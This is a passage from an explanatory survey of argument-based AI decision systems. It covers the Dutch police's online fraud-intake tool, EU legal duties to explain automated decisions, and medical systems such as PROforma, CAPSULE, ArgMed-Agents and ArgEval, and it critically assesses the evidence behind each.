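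Other researchers look for the reasons in the text given to the model, using methods that pick out the passages that most affect its classification of a case. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome* (2026) tested this on judgments about Article 6 and Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. It measured how the predictions changed when the model was given only the selected passages or the text without them, and asked legal experts to assess the passages. The experts disagreed with the selections, but this does not by itself show that the methods misidentified the passages that influenced the model. The model may equally have classified the cases on poor grounds, since a passage can influence its output without being a good legal reason for it.

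### Language models that supply the factors

Collenette and colleagues propose a hybrid in which a language model reads a judgment, identifies the factors and passes them to a symbolic program, so that users would no longer have to answer the questions. The hybrid would still need examples labelled by experts. Researchers have annotated 695 Article 6 cases for this purpose. The labels have to be consistent, because a model trained on careless labels will pass their mistakes on to the program.

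Language models can also write the whole three-step argument. In 2025, Li Zhang, Morgan Gray and colleagues tested eight models, giving each a current case and two precedents with their factors already listed. When an argument was possible, the models avoided inventing factors more than 90% of the time, but they often left out relevant ones. In the hardest test, where the cases had no factors in common, most of the models wrote an argument despite instructions to stop if none was possible.

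In the bakery case, the equivalent error would be to cite a precedent about a stolen customer list and claim that it resembles the recipe dispute. A symbolic program can catch this by comparing the factor lists and rejecting any citation without a shared factor. It cannot detect a factor that the language model missed in the original documents, so a lawyer would have to read those documents too, or at least check the passage behind each factor.

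### Online fraud reports to the Dutch police

Since September 2019, the Dutch police have used an argument-based system to handle the public's reports of online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and sellers who take payment and send nothing. *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2020) puts the volume at 40,000 complaints a year. The old web form often left out facts that police analysts needed, so they had to contact the complainant. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the new system, reports that people had used it more than 300,000 times.

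The complainant first describes in ordinary Dutch what happened. The program searches the text for hand-written patterns that show, for instance, that the complainant paid, and displays what it found so that the complainant can correct it. The developers chose these patterns after trying machine learning for this step. They had also tried to predict the advice directly from the complaint, but those predictions did not account for missing information and were hard to explain.

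Experts from the police and the public prosecution service helped write the system's 43 rules. The main rule follows the Dutch Criminal Code, which defines fraud as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. The program can ask about 15 facts. Its seven possible recommendations include accepting the complaint, referring it to a human expert, treating it as a civil dispute and rejecting it. The rules use the ASPIC+ framework, and the program applies the grounded semantics because it is cautious, which suits police work.

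#### When the questions stop

The program stops asking questions when every recommendation is *stable*, meaning that no further answer could change its status. Three simplified rules from Odekerken's thesis show how this works:

- A fake tracking code is a deceptive trick.
- A fake payment is a deceptive trick.
- If the complainant paid, nothing arrived and there was a deceptive trick, the case is fraud.

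Suppose the complaint establishes that nothing arrived and that the tracking code was fake. A question about a fake payment would be pointless, because the program has already found a deceptive trick. Whether the complainant paid still matters, because the rules support a conclusion of fraud only if they did. Either answer makes the conclusion stable, so the program stops.

The full system is harder to check, since the 15 facts allow 5,443,200 consistent combinations of yes, no and unknown. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) notes that detecting stability is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. Odekerken and colleagues developed an approximation that averaged 1.7 milliseconds when Odekerken tested it on the fraud rules. The approximation never declares an unstable conclusion stable, so the program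 does not stop asking questions too early. It can miss stability, however, and the program may then ask a question that no longer matters. When several questions remain relevant, the program asks the one that the experts ranked highest.

This guarantee is useful to an auditor because a stable conclusion would stay the same however the remaining questions were answered, whereas an ordinary argument graph shows only that a conclusion follows from the recorded facts. The guarantee still depends on the rules being correct, the answers being true, and the 15 facts including everything relevant.

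#### What complainants are told

The developers worked out in advance every minimal set of facts that makes the recommendation to reject a complaint stable, and wrote a short text for each. The program shows complainants the first text that matches their answers instead of an argument graph. For example, the text might advise against filing a complaint because the purchase was from a trusted web shop and is therefore probably not fraud.

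The text gives a real reason for the advice, since the facts it mentions are enough to produce the recommendation under the rules. But if two sets of facts each justify rejection, the complainant sees only the first and may be misled, like the earlier patient who paid for a new kidney test.

#### How well it works

Police analysts assess submitted complaints, typically without relying on the system's advice, and agree with it in about 85% of cases. Odekerken attributes some of the disagreement to the delay before the analyst decides, during which the police may have identified a web shop as fraudulent. In a poll shown after use, people rated the system 4.3 out of 5 on average.

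The 85% figure covers only submitted complaints. Someone who follows mistaken advice not to file one never reaches an analyst, so it cannot show how often the system turns away real victims. The police could find out by having analysts review a random sample of abandoned reports.

Experiments on trust show why that check matters. Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* reports that specific reasons substantially increased trust in the tool. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) tested a mock version in two representative surveys, with 717 and 1,005 participants. Explanations of any kind increased trust and, in the first survey, made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of what the explanation says. If so, a poor explanation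 could be almost as effective as a good one at persuading a real victim not to report a fraud.

#### Web shops and other uses

A second police system combines rules with precedents. It reads a suspicious web shop's pages and uses rules to establish factors, such as a fake trustmark, that count for or against the shop. It compares these factors with those of shops that analysts have already classified. An analyst can correct the factors and makes the final decision, which may lead to the shop being taken offline. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) uses a simplified version to show how such a system could explain why it classified a shop as fraudulent rather than honest. In that example, a retracted complaint would normally prevent an investigation, but not if the police already know the shop's owner.

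In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2023), edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, Odekerken describes two further police tools at the proof-of-concept stage. One helps officers choose among more than 600 types of crime, and the other suggests what to do next.

### Legal duties to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent, and generally gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR does not generally cover police work on criminal offences, which has a separate EU directive, so the Dutch fraud system probably falls under different rules.

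The EU Court of Justice clarified Article 15 in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

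The words "actually applied" affect the choice of method. A system such as the Dutch one can report the rules it used. An explanation in the style of Prakken and Ratsma, fitted to a network's output, gives grounds for the result but does not establish which principles the network applied. It would probably need further evidence to satisfy the ruling.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, but only when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

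Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026, not 2 August 2027 as Prajescu and Confalonieri state. The later date was for other provisions, including those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest. Because Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, a postponement could also delay its practical effect.

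### Whether argumentation is the best way to comply

Prajescu and Confalonieri argue that computational argumentation is the best way to meet these duties, because legal disputes already consist of arguments that new information can defeat, and the regulations call for explanations that people can understand and contest. They compare argumentation with explanations based on examples, rules or a mixture of the two. They argue that examples leave the underlying principle unstated and that rules work poorly in new situations. They also claim that people cannot challenge either kind of explanation.

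That last claim is too strong. The loan applicant in the example by Leofante and colleagues had a good objection to a rule, and needed only to see it and have someone reconsider it. Prajescu and Confalonieri report no experiment comparing the four kinds of explanation, and they list tests in real judicial settings as future work.

The paper's own examples also show how easily people can misread an argument graph. In one, a publisher accuses a blogger of unlawfully using excerpts from a book, and the blogger replies that the article named the book and its author. This reply attacks the accusation and is itself unattacked. Under Dung's semantics the accusation must therefore fail, but the paper accepts it and declares the publisher the winner. The semantics also reject the blogger's claim to have acted lawfully. The underlying fault is in the graph, which lets naming the author defeat the accusation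 by itself, although this is only one condition for lawful quotation. An abstract dialectical framework could state the conditions together.

In another example, about a traffic accident, the paper chooses the preferred extension with the most arguments, but the semantics do not rank preferred extensions by size. This graph has two, and the claim that the driver was at fault appears in only one. The semantics therefore leave the driver's fault undecided, although the paper treats it as settled. Readers can find both mistakes because the paper lists every attack, which supports its case for transparency, but a court that relied on the printed conclusions would still have decided wrongly.

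These provisions also don't specify a format for the explanation, which makes the law more flexible than the case for argumentation suggests. The Court of Justice has suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which can be done without an argument graph. For example, a lender with a simple scoring formula could tell an applicant that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval. This would help the applicant more than a graph of the lender's reasoning, unless the applicant wanted to dispute the formula itself.

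#### Dialogues for contesting a decision

The case for argumentation is stronger when someone wants to contest a decision. Dignum and colleagues point out that the GDPR gives people the right to do so but does not specify the procedure or whether the justification should come from the automated system or the organisation that uses it. They propose the formal dialogue described earlier.

An institution might allow a person to object that a decision is unfair, that it rests on a factual error, that the institution applied the wrong rule, or that it approved someone else in the same position. The last objection is an argument from precedent. A person could also object to how the institution classified a fact, such as when it counts an applicant's adult children as dependants.

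In one example, the institution says that the applicant cannot have a youth loan because they are over 18. The applicant replies that they are under 25 and unemployed. If the loan's conditions contain an exception for such people, the reply is stronger and the institution must find another argument. It might point out that the applicant's identity card shows an age of 26. The applicant could then dispute the card or lose the appeal.

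Each possible ending can carry an obligation, such as a duty to amend the decision, whereas an explanation alone does not oblige anyone to act. But the institution decides which kinds of argument count, so it could exclude the most inconvenient ones. Dignum and colleagues answer that people should be able to contest that choice as well. They cite a prototype of an automated arbitrator, but their proposal includes no test with real appeals. The proposal also leaves in place the right to human intervention under Article 22, so an institution would still need staff with the authority to change the result.

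#### The cost of writing the rules

The Dutch fraud system has 43 rules about one kind of crime and took several years to develop. Odekerken reports that the rules defining fraud were fairly easy to write, but the counterarguments were not. The police normally expect a complainant to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date. When they decided to also accept reports from people who had realised in time that it was fraud and not paid, the experts struggled to say whether a short wait should still count against the report. The developers built a display that showed the effect of each change, and they worked through sample cases with the experts.

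Some of this work is useful whatever technology is used, because the organisation has to decide what its policy is. Collenette and colleagues also argue that hand-built models are easier to update when the law changes than machine-learning systems, which need new cases for retraining. The effort may be reasonable for a narrow, frequent decision with settled rules, such as the intake of fraud reports. It is harder to justify for a rare decision, or for one that depends on many facts nobody has listed.

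Language models could reduce the cost by drafting the rules for experts to review. If a model drafted the 43 fraud rules once, the police could test them on sample cases and keep them fixed. If it wrote new arguments for each complaint, someone would have to check them each time, and complainants would lose the assurance that the same rules apply to everyone.

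## Argument-based systems in medicine

Doctors often have to choose between treatments that all have drawbacks, and they work from published guidelines that a program can encode. John Fox, a British researcher in medical computing, worked for decades on systems that set out arguments for and against each option. By the 1990s, doctors were trying such systems in experiments, but people still had to write the arguments by hand.

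### Decisions as lists of reasons

Fox's group developed PROforma, a computer language for turning clinical guidelines into tasks that a program can carry out. An *enquiry* gathers data, a *decision* chooses between options, an *action* does something such as sending the patient home, and a *plan* combines these tasks. Fox, Cooper and Glasspool (2013), in *A Canonical Theory of Dynamic Decision-Making*, explain how a decision works:

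1. The program retrieves the options from its knowledge base.
2. It applies its rules to the patient's data and builds arguments for and against each option.
3. It combines the arguments into an order of preference.
4. It recommends an option if the option meets a condition that the designer has written, or acts on it directly if the system runs without supervision.

The simplest way to combine the arguments is to count those in favour of an option and subtract those against. In the drug case, two arguments favour giving the drug (it treats the infection, and the guideline recommends it) and one opposes it (the kidney reading is low), so it scores +1. Waiting has one argument for it (the doctor will learn the true kidney function) and one against (the infection continues), so it scores 0, and the system recommends the drug. A doctor can check this in seconds. But counting gives a mild rash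 the same weight as kidney failure, so PROforma also lets designers give arguments different strengths.

Reasons can also undermine each other. Fox and colleagues describe a choice with one reason for option A, one for option B, and a third that casts doubt on the first. The program can then rank B above A by logic alone, without numbers. In their theory, a system should stop gathering information and commit to its preferred option once more information would not change the preference, or once getting it would cost more than a wrong decision. The first condition resembles the stability test in the Dutch fraud system.

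*Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* describes the program that runs PROforma guidelines. The program records which tasks are complete and the value of each data item. If the hospital kept this record, an auditor could use it to establish what data the system had when it made its recommendation.

Fox and colleagues report that clinicians find the language natural to use and that its applications include the triage service of NHS Direct, a British health advice line. The program's main limitation is that it can only choose options and give reasons that someone has already written.

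### Prescribing with and without the reasons

*Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (Walton, Gierl et al., 1997) reports an early experiment on whether doctors prescribe better when they can read the reasons for and against a drug. Of 50 randomly chosen general practitioners invited from Oxfordshire, 42 agreed to take part. (The lead author is Robert Walton, not the philosopher Douglas Walton.) Fox was a co-author and headed the laboratory that built the system. The article does not mention PROforma, but CAPSULE's explanations also listed points for and against a drug, such as that it was generic and recommended by the national formulary but relatively expensive.

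The researchers built the cases from the notes of patients who had visited a health centre on one morning in 1994. A panel of five experts agreed on a ranked list of treatments for each case. Every doctor then prescribed for 36 cases, 12 with each of three kinds of help:

| | Alphabetical list of drugs | Ranked list | Ranked list with reasons available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug (median) | 50% | 36% | 35% |
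| Agreement with the experts, out of 8 (median) | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The ranked list clearly helped, but the reasons made no significant difference. Doctors could see the reasons with one keystroke, yet 17 of the 42 never looked at them. In interviews afterwards, 22 of 41 doctors said the system helped them choose a treatment, but only five said the explanations were helpful.

The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. By mistake, the researchers did not use each set of cases equally often with each kind of help. Doctors with access to reasons mostly saw the first set, while those with only the ranked list mostly saw the other two. Walton and colleagues concluded after further analysis that this had not biased the trial, but the imbalance affects the comparison between the two ranked lists most. An earlier pilot had favoured explanations. Doctors in it ignored a cheaper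 drug in 20% of cases with the ranked list and 12% when reasons were available.

For an auditor, the more important limit is that CAPSULE was never wrong by the experiment's standard. Its knowledge base of 800 facts reproduced the expert panel's decisions exactly, and the researchers scored the doctors by their agreement with the same panel. A doctor who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have chosen the panel's preferred drug every time. The experiment could therefore measure whether reasons persuade doctors to follow good advice, but it could not test whether they help doctors reject bad advice.

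### Breast cancer clinics and team meetings

Fox's group later turned to breast cancer. In a 2006 article, Patkar, Hurt and colleagues tested a web-based system for triple assessment, which combines a physical examination, imaging and a tissue sample to find out whether a lump is cancerous. Twenty-four breast clinicians from British hospitals worked with and without the system in a crossover experiment. They departed from the guidelines 60 times in 120 decisions without it and 16 times in 120 with it.

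The effect is large, but it is again a measure of agreement with the guidelines that the system contains. The clinicians could have reached that agreement by reading the arguments or by copying the recommendation. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a third condition with recommendations but no arguments, like the plain ranked list in CAPSULE.

The group then built MATE, a tool for the weekly meetings at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on each patient's treatment. According to *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, such a tool can assess all the available data about a patient, including other illnesses, and link each recommendation to the evidence behind it. The Royal Free Hospital in London was the first to try MATE.

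*Using computerised decision support to improve compliance of cancer multidisciplinary meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2012) compared MATE's recommendations with the team's in 984 cases. MATE's recommendations agreed with the guidelines in 97% of cases and the team's in 93.2%, a difference of about 37 cases. MATE also identified 61% more patients who might be eligible for clinical trials than the team did.

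The finding about trials is probably more useful, because busy specialists can easily overlook a trial's entry criteria, and a program can check them for every patient. The difference in agreement with the guidelines is harder to interpret. MATE takes its recommendations from guidelines, so one would expect it to agree with them. In some of the 37 or so cases, the team may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline, such as the patient's wishes. This was an observational study at one hospital, without a control group, and it did not measure whether patients did better. Patkar, Acosta and colleagues called for more rigorous evaluation.

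### Arguments from trial results

A clinical guideline contains someone's judgement about the evidence, and a doctor may want to inspect that judgement. In the early 2010s, computer scientist Anthony Hunter and oncologist Matthew Williams developed a method that builds arguments directly from the results of clinical trials.

The method starts from a table in which each row compares two treatments on one outcome. Suppose the hospital has two antibiotics. In one trial, the first cured 90% of patients and the second 80%. In another, 6% of patients on the first had kidney damage, compared with 2% on the second. The program turns these rows into arguments:

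- The first antibiotic is better, because it cures more patients.
- The second antibiotic is better, because it damages fewer kidneys.

The two arguments attack each other because their conclusions conflict. A stated preference between them decides which attack succeeds, and this preference can depend on the size of each effect as well as the kind of outcome. A doctor could prefer the better cure rate when the difference in kidney damage is under five percentage points, as it is here, and prefer safety when the difference is larger. The value rankings described earlier cannot express this, because they ignore the size of a benefit.

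Another kind of argument attacks arguments based on weak evidence. If the difference in kidney damage was not statistically significant, the program adds an argument of this kind, which defeats the second argument whatever the doctor prefers. Dung's semantics then determine which arguments are accepted. Hunter and Williams compared the method with three published guidelines, and in each case its top-ranked treatment was one the guideline recommended.

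Agreement with three guidelines is modest evidence of accuracy. The method also makes recommendations easier to inspect, because a doctor who disagrees with one can find out whether the disagreement concerns a trial's result, its quality, or the importance of an outcome. A guideline's text often merges these into a single recommendation. The method still depends on someone extracting the trial results correctly, and it cannot correct for unpublished trials.

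### Patients with several illnesses

Guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time, so a patient with several illnesses can receive conflicting advice. For example, a guideline on infections may recommend a drug that a guideline on kidney disease advises against. Each is sound for its own disease, and neither states which should take priority. Argumentation suits this problem because it can keep both recommendations on record while the doctor decides between them.

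Fox and colleagues simulate such a conflict with two software agents, one covering heart disease and the other drug safety. The patient, Mrs Smith, has had a heart attack and needs a drug to prevent pain and blood clots. The heart agent counts the arguments and provisionally ranks aspirin above clopidogrel, partly because aspirin is cheaper. It then queries the safety agent, which finds in her records that she has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining that aspirin makes worse. The heart agent requests the reasons, adds this argument to its own list and switches to clopidogrel.

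Atkinson and colleagues' very similar example, described earlier, ended with the choice of aspirin because a third agent pointed out that a stomach-protecting drug could be given with it. The safety agent in Fox's simulation also has such drugs, called proton-pump inhibitors, in its knowledge base, but lists them as an alternative to aspirin rather than an addition. Fox and colleagues state that they did not intend the example to be medically realistic. It still illustrates a general risk, because a reader could follow every argument in this exchange without learning that the two drugs could be combined.

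CONSULT, a research project led from King's College London, applied argumentation to the care of people recovering from a stroke, who often have other long-term conditions. Its system combined readings from devices at home, such as blood pressure monitors, with the patient's health record and treatment guidelines. It proposed treatments using argument schemes and raised objections using critical questions. When guidelines conflicted, it used further arguments to justify prioritising one recommendation over another, for example because the patient preferred it.

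These priority arguments record a part of the decision that doctors often leave unstated. If the hospital gives the antibiotic despite the kidney guideline, the record can show that it did so because the infection was life-threatening. The patient's kidney specialist can then dispute that reason. But the priority arguments do not establish that the guidelines' rules were encoded correctly or that the home readings were accurate.

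### A language model that questions its own advice

Researchers have since tried to have language models supply the medical knowledge. Hong, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *ArgMed-Agents*, describe a system in which several copies of a model argue about a patient. It draws on argument schemes from clinical research, including one for treatment decisions: given the facts about the patient and a goal, a decision that promotes the goal should be considered. Four critical questions come with it:

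- Is there evidence that the decision promotes the goal?
- Has it caused side effects?
- Can it achieve the goal?
- Are there alternatives?

A *generator* proposes a treatment, and a *verifier* answers the critical questions about it. If an answer is unfavourable, the verifier returns the reason and the generator writes an argument that attacks the original one. When the exchange ends, a *reasoner* assembles the arguments into a graph, and a program searches for sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Treatments always attack one another, so no set contains more than one treatment. Arguments about facts, such as side effects, can attack treatments, but treatments cannot attack them.

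In one example, an 18-year-old woman with recurrent headaches and a tremor needs a drug to prevent the headaches. The system proposes valproic acid, propranolol and verapamil. It generates two objections to valproic acid, that the drug can harm the liver and a developing fetus, and that it may worsen the tremor. No argument attacks these objections, so the system rejects valproic acid. The arguments for propranolol and verapamil attack only each other, so the system lists both drugs as acceptable.

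A doctor would see at once why the system rejected valproic acid. But the graph shows no reason to choose between the other two, even though propranolol is also a standard treatment for this kind of tremor. The critical questions are designed to find objections, so the graph can leave out an additional benefit.

#### Accuracy and predictability

Hong and colleagues tested the system on 300 questions each from MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which contains questions about research abstracts. They left out questions that only tested general knowledge.

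| Method, using GPT-4 | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Chain of thought | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| ArgMed-Agents | 83.3% | 81.6% |

With the older GPT-3.5, the system also beat the better of the two baselines on both sets, by 9.4 and 6.8 points. These gains are larger than in most of the experiments on argument graphs described earlier. But the system makes many more requests to the model than either baseline, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the argumentation. A fair test would give the chain-of-thought method the same number of attempts.

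Hong and colleagues measured explainability by how accurately a language model, trained for the task, could predict the system's decision from its record. On 100 MedQA questions, the model predicted the decision correctly 91% of the time from ArgMed-Agents' records, 73% from chains of thought and 68% from ordinary explanations. From the records of an older system with hand-written medical rules, it was right 95% of the time.

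The measure shows that the decision is easy to recover from the record, which is useful for an auditor. It is close to procedural faithfulness, since the record includes the whole graph from which the program computes the acceptable decisions. It doesn't test whether the reader would notice a mistake. A clear argument for a dangerous drug would score as well as one for a safe drug. No human users took part in these experiments, though Hong and colleagues claim the explanations increase users' confidence.

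#### When no treatment survives

Sometimes every proposed treatment is defeated. Hong and colleagues conjecture that this happens exactly when the model has made a clinical reasoning error, which would give the system a built-in way to detect such errors. They found identifiable errors in 63% of the cases where no treatment was acceptable. They attribute 76% of these errors to conflicts in the model's medical knowledge and the rest to gaps in it.

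The conjecture is therefore false as stated if the other 37% really contained no errors. The alarm could still be useful, because a hospital could send all such cases to a doctor and accept some unnecessary referrals. The opposite failure, in which the model makes an error and a treatment is accepted anyway, is more dangerous for patients. Hong and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

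### Reusable graphs for brain tumour treatment

ArgMed-Agents generates new arguments for every patient, so a doctor who corrects an argument cannot be sure that the correction will apply to the next patient. Dejl and colleagues demonstrate global contestability with ArgEval, which instead builds a general graph for each treatment in advance and reuses it. They tested it on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

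#### How the graphs are built

The researchers started with four clinical guidelines from Europe, the United States and Britain. They picked out the relevant pages and used document-processing software to split them into passages. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, merged related passages and removed irrelevant ones, leaving 67, and then extracted a hierarchy of 179 treatments from them. The researchers kept nine that were specific, did not combine several therapies, and appeared in at least three of the four guidelines. These included surgery, two schedules of radiotherapy, and the chemotherapy drug temozolomide. An oncologist reviewed the list and judged that it covered the most common single treatments, along with some less relevant ones.

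For each treatment, a language model then writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score, and states the condition under which it applies. The model then converts the condition into a form that a program can check. One argument against surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves a part of the brain with a critical function, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well a patient can carry out daily activities from 0 to 100.

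For each new patient, the language model fills in a list of parameters, such as age and Karnofsky score, from the case description. The program deletes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments attached to it, and computes the treatment's final strength with DF-QuAD.

In the drug case, the general graph might contain the guideline's recommendation at 0.8 for every patient, and the kidney objection at 0.7 for patients whose reading is below the limit. With a starting score of 0.5, the drug has a strength of 0.55 for a patient with a low reading and 0.9 for a patient with a normal one. If a doctor raises the objection from 0.7 to 0.9, the strength falls to 0.45 for every future patient with a low reading, so the system withholds the drug from all of them. Patients with normal readings are unaffected.

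This design makes inspection more practical, because a hospital could have specialists review nine graphs before the system advises on any patient. It also limits hidden influences. The scores and arguments are already fixed, so a remark in the patient's file can affect the result only through the extracted parameters.

#### The test patients

Dejl and colleagues created 360 patients, one for each combination of five parameters: four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model turned each combination into a short case description. Sex is normally irrelevant to the choice of treatment and served as a distraction, so the 360 patients represent 180 distinct clinical profiles.

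Each patient had one of three labels for each of the nine treatments: "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended". This gave 3,240 labels in total. The labels came from rules that an oncologist had helped write and reviewed, not from real patients' outcomes. A high score therefore means that the system's output matches one account of normal practice, not that its patients would live longer. The test also leaves out other illnesses, other medicines and combined treatments, although doctors usually combine surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy to treat glioblastoma.

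A strength matched the label "recommended" if it was between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" if it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" if it was between 0 and 0.5. The ranges overlap deliberately to allow for uncertainty in medicine. But if the ranges include their end points, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. This matters for ArgEval because a treatment that starts at 0.5 and loses all its arguments stays at 0.5. The researchers therefore also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, with 1 as a perfect ranking.

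#### Results and cost

They tested eight variants of ArgEval with each of two language models. The baselines were the plain model, which read the relevant guideline passages and scored each treatment directly, and a version of ArgLLMs that wrote new arguments for each patient. The table shows the variants with the highest and lowest match rates:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b: labels matched | gpt-oss-20b: ranking | Qwen3-30B: labels matched | Qwen3-30B: ranking |
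|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.878 | 0.958 | 0.863 | 0.953 |
| ArgLLMs, best match rate | 0.868 | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.974 |
| ArgEval, best match rate | 0.849 | 0.942 | 0.882 | 0.977 |
| ArgEval, worst match rate | 0.443 | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.896 |

The best variant of ArgEval matched slightly more labels than either plain model, but the average over all sixteen variants was only 0.73. A hospital would have to choose a variant before knowing which would do best, with little guidance from these results. A second layer of arguments helped in some variants and hurt in others, as did an argument scheme written with a medical expert. Dejl and colleagues attribute the variation to the shared graphs, because a flaw in one graph affects every patient, just as a correction does.

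In all eight comparisons, the system matched fewer labels when the language model chose a treatment's starting score than when the score was set to a neutral 0.5. In the earlier experiments on factual claims, the model's own estimate had improved accuracy. The results probably differ because the model was then assessing the specific claim in question, whereas here it rates a treatment in general, before it has seen the patient, and a treatment that deserves a high score overall may be wrong for a frail 85-year-old.

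Each variant of ArgEval generated at most 2.3 million tokens of text over the whole test, including graph construction, compared with at least 5.4 million for the plain model and 19.9 million for ArgLLMs. The plain model reconsidered the guidelines for each treatment and each patient, while ArgEval needed the language model only to extract each patient's parameters. The difference would grow with the number of patients, since the hospital builds the graphs only once. These figures exclude the tokens used to extract the list of treatments, a step all the methods shared.

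### Correcting the shared graphs

Dejl and colleagues' correction of their system's advice for one patient, described earlier, shows how far the effects of a correction can spread. They started from a gpt-oss-20b variant with a match rate of 0.801. The patient was elderly and had a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The system correctly recommended the shorter course of radiotherapy but ranked the longer course and surgery too high.

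The two mistakes had different causes. The graph for the longer course contained the right objections, namely that the shorter course usually suits elderly patients better, but four supporting arguments, based mainly on the patient's good general condition, outweighed them. The researchers raised the scores of the two objections and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the treatment's strength fell just below 0.5.

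For surgery, the general graph also contained the right objections, but the program deleted them because the language model had failed to infer that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers fixed this by clarifying the descriptions of two parameters, which the model then extracted correctly.

After these changes, the match rate over all 360 patients rose from 0.801 to 0.878, which is about 250 more matched labels, and the ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. The corrected system beat every other method using the same language model, though it matched only about three more labels than the plain model.

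This is direct evidence that a correction made for one patient can improve decisions about others. The size of the improvement may depend heavily on the test set. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus and half were 75 or older, so both faults affected many cases, and real patients are more varied. The test set also included the patient for whom the researchers had made the correction. Testing the repaired graphs on new patients, with labels from a different oncologist, would show how much of the improvement generalises.

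The second mistake would be especially hard for a doctor to find, because the program had already removed the objection about the tumour's location from this patient's graph for surgery. A display could reduce this problem by listing the deleted arguments and the condition that each one failed. An oncologist who read "surgery is risky if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain: does not apply to this patient" could dispute that specific statement. The list would not help if the language model had never written the objection.

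### Whether doctors would find the errors

None of the studies described here measured whether clinicians find a system's errors by reading its arguments. The studies of prescribing and breast cancer measured agreement with experts or guidelines. A language model, rather than clinicians, read the records of ArgMed-Agents, and ArgEval's designers corrected the system themselves. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

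Vasileiou and colleagues see ArgMed-Agents as a step towards recommendations that a doctor can negotiate. In their example, a system argues against a treatment because of a possible drug interaction, and the physician replies that the patient's genetic profile reduces the risk. The physician is responding to an objection that the system has stated. To correct an error like the one about surgery, the physician would have to raise an objection that the system had left out, with nothing on the screen to prompt it.

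CAPSULE's crossover design would suit the test proposed earlier, in which doctors judge a mix of right and wrong recommendations with and without the arguments. The researchers should also record which doctors open the arguments, since 40% of those in the original experiment never did.
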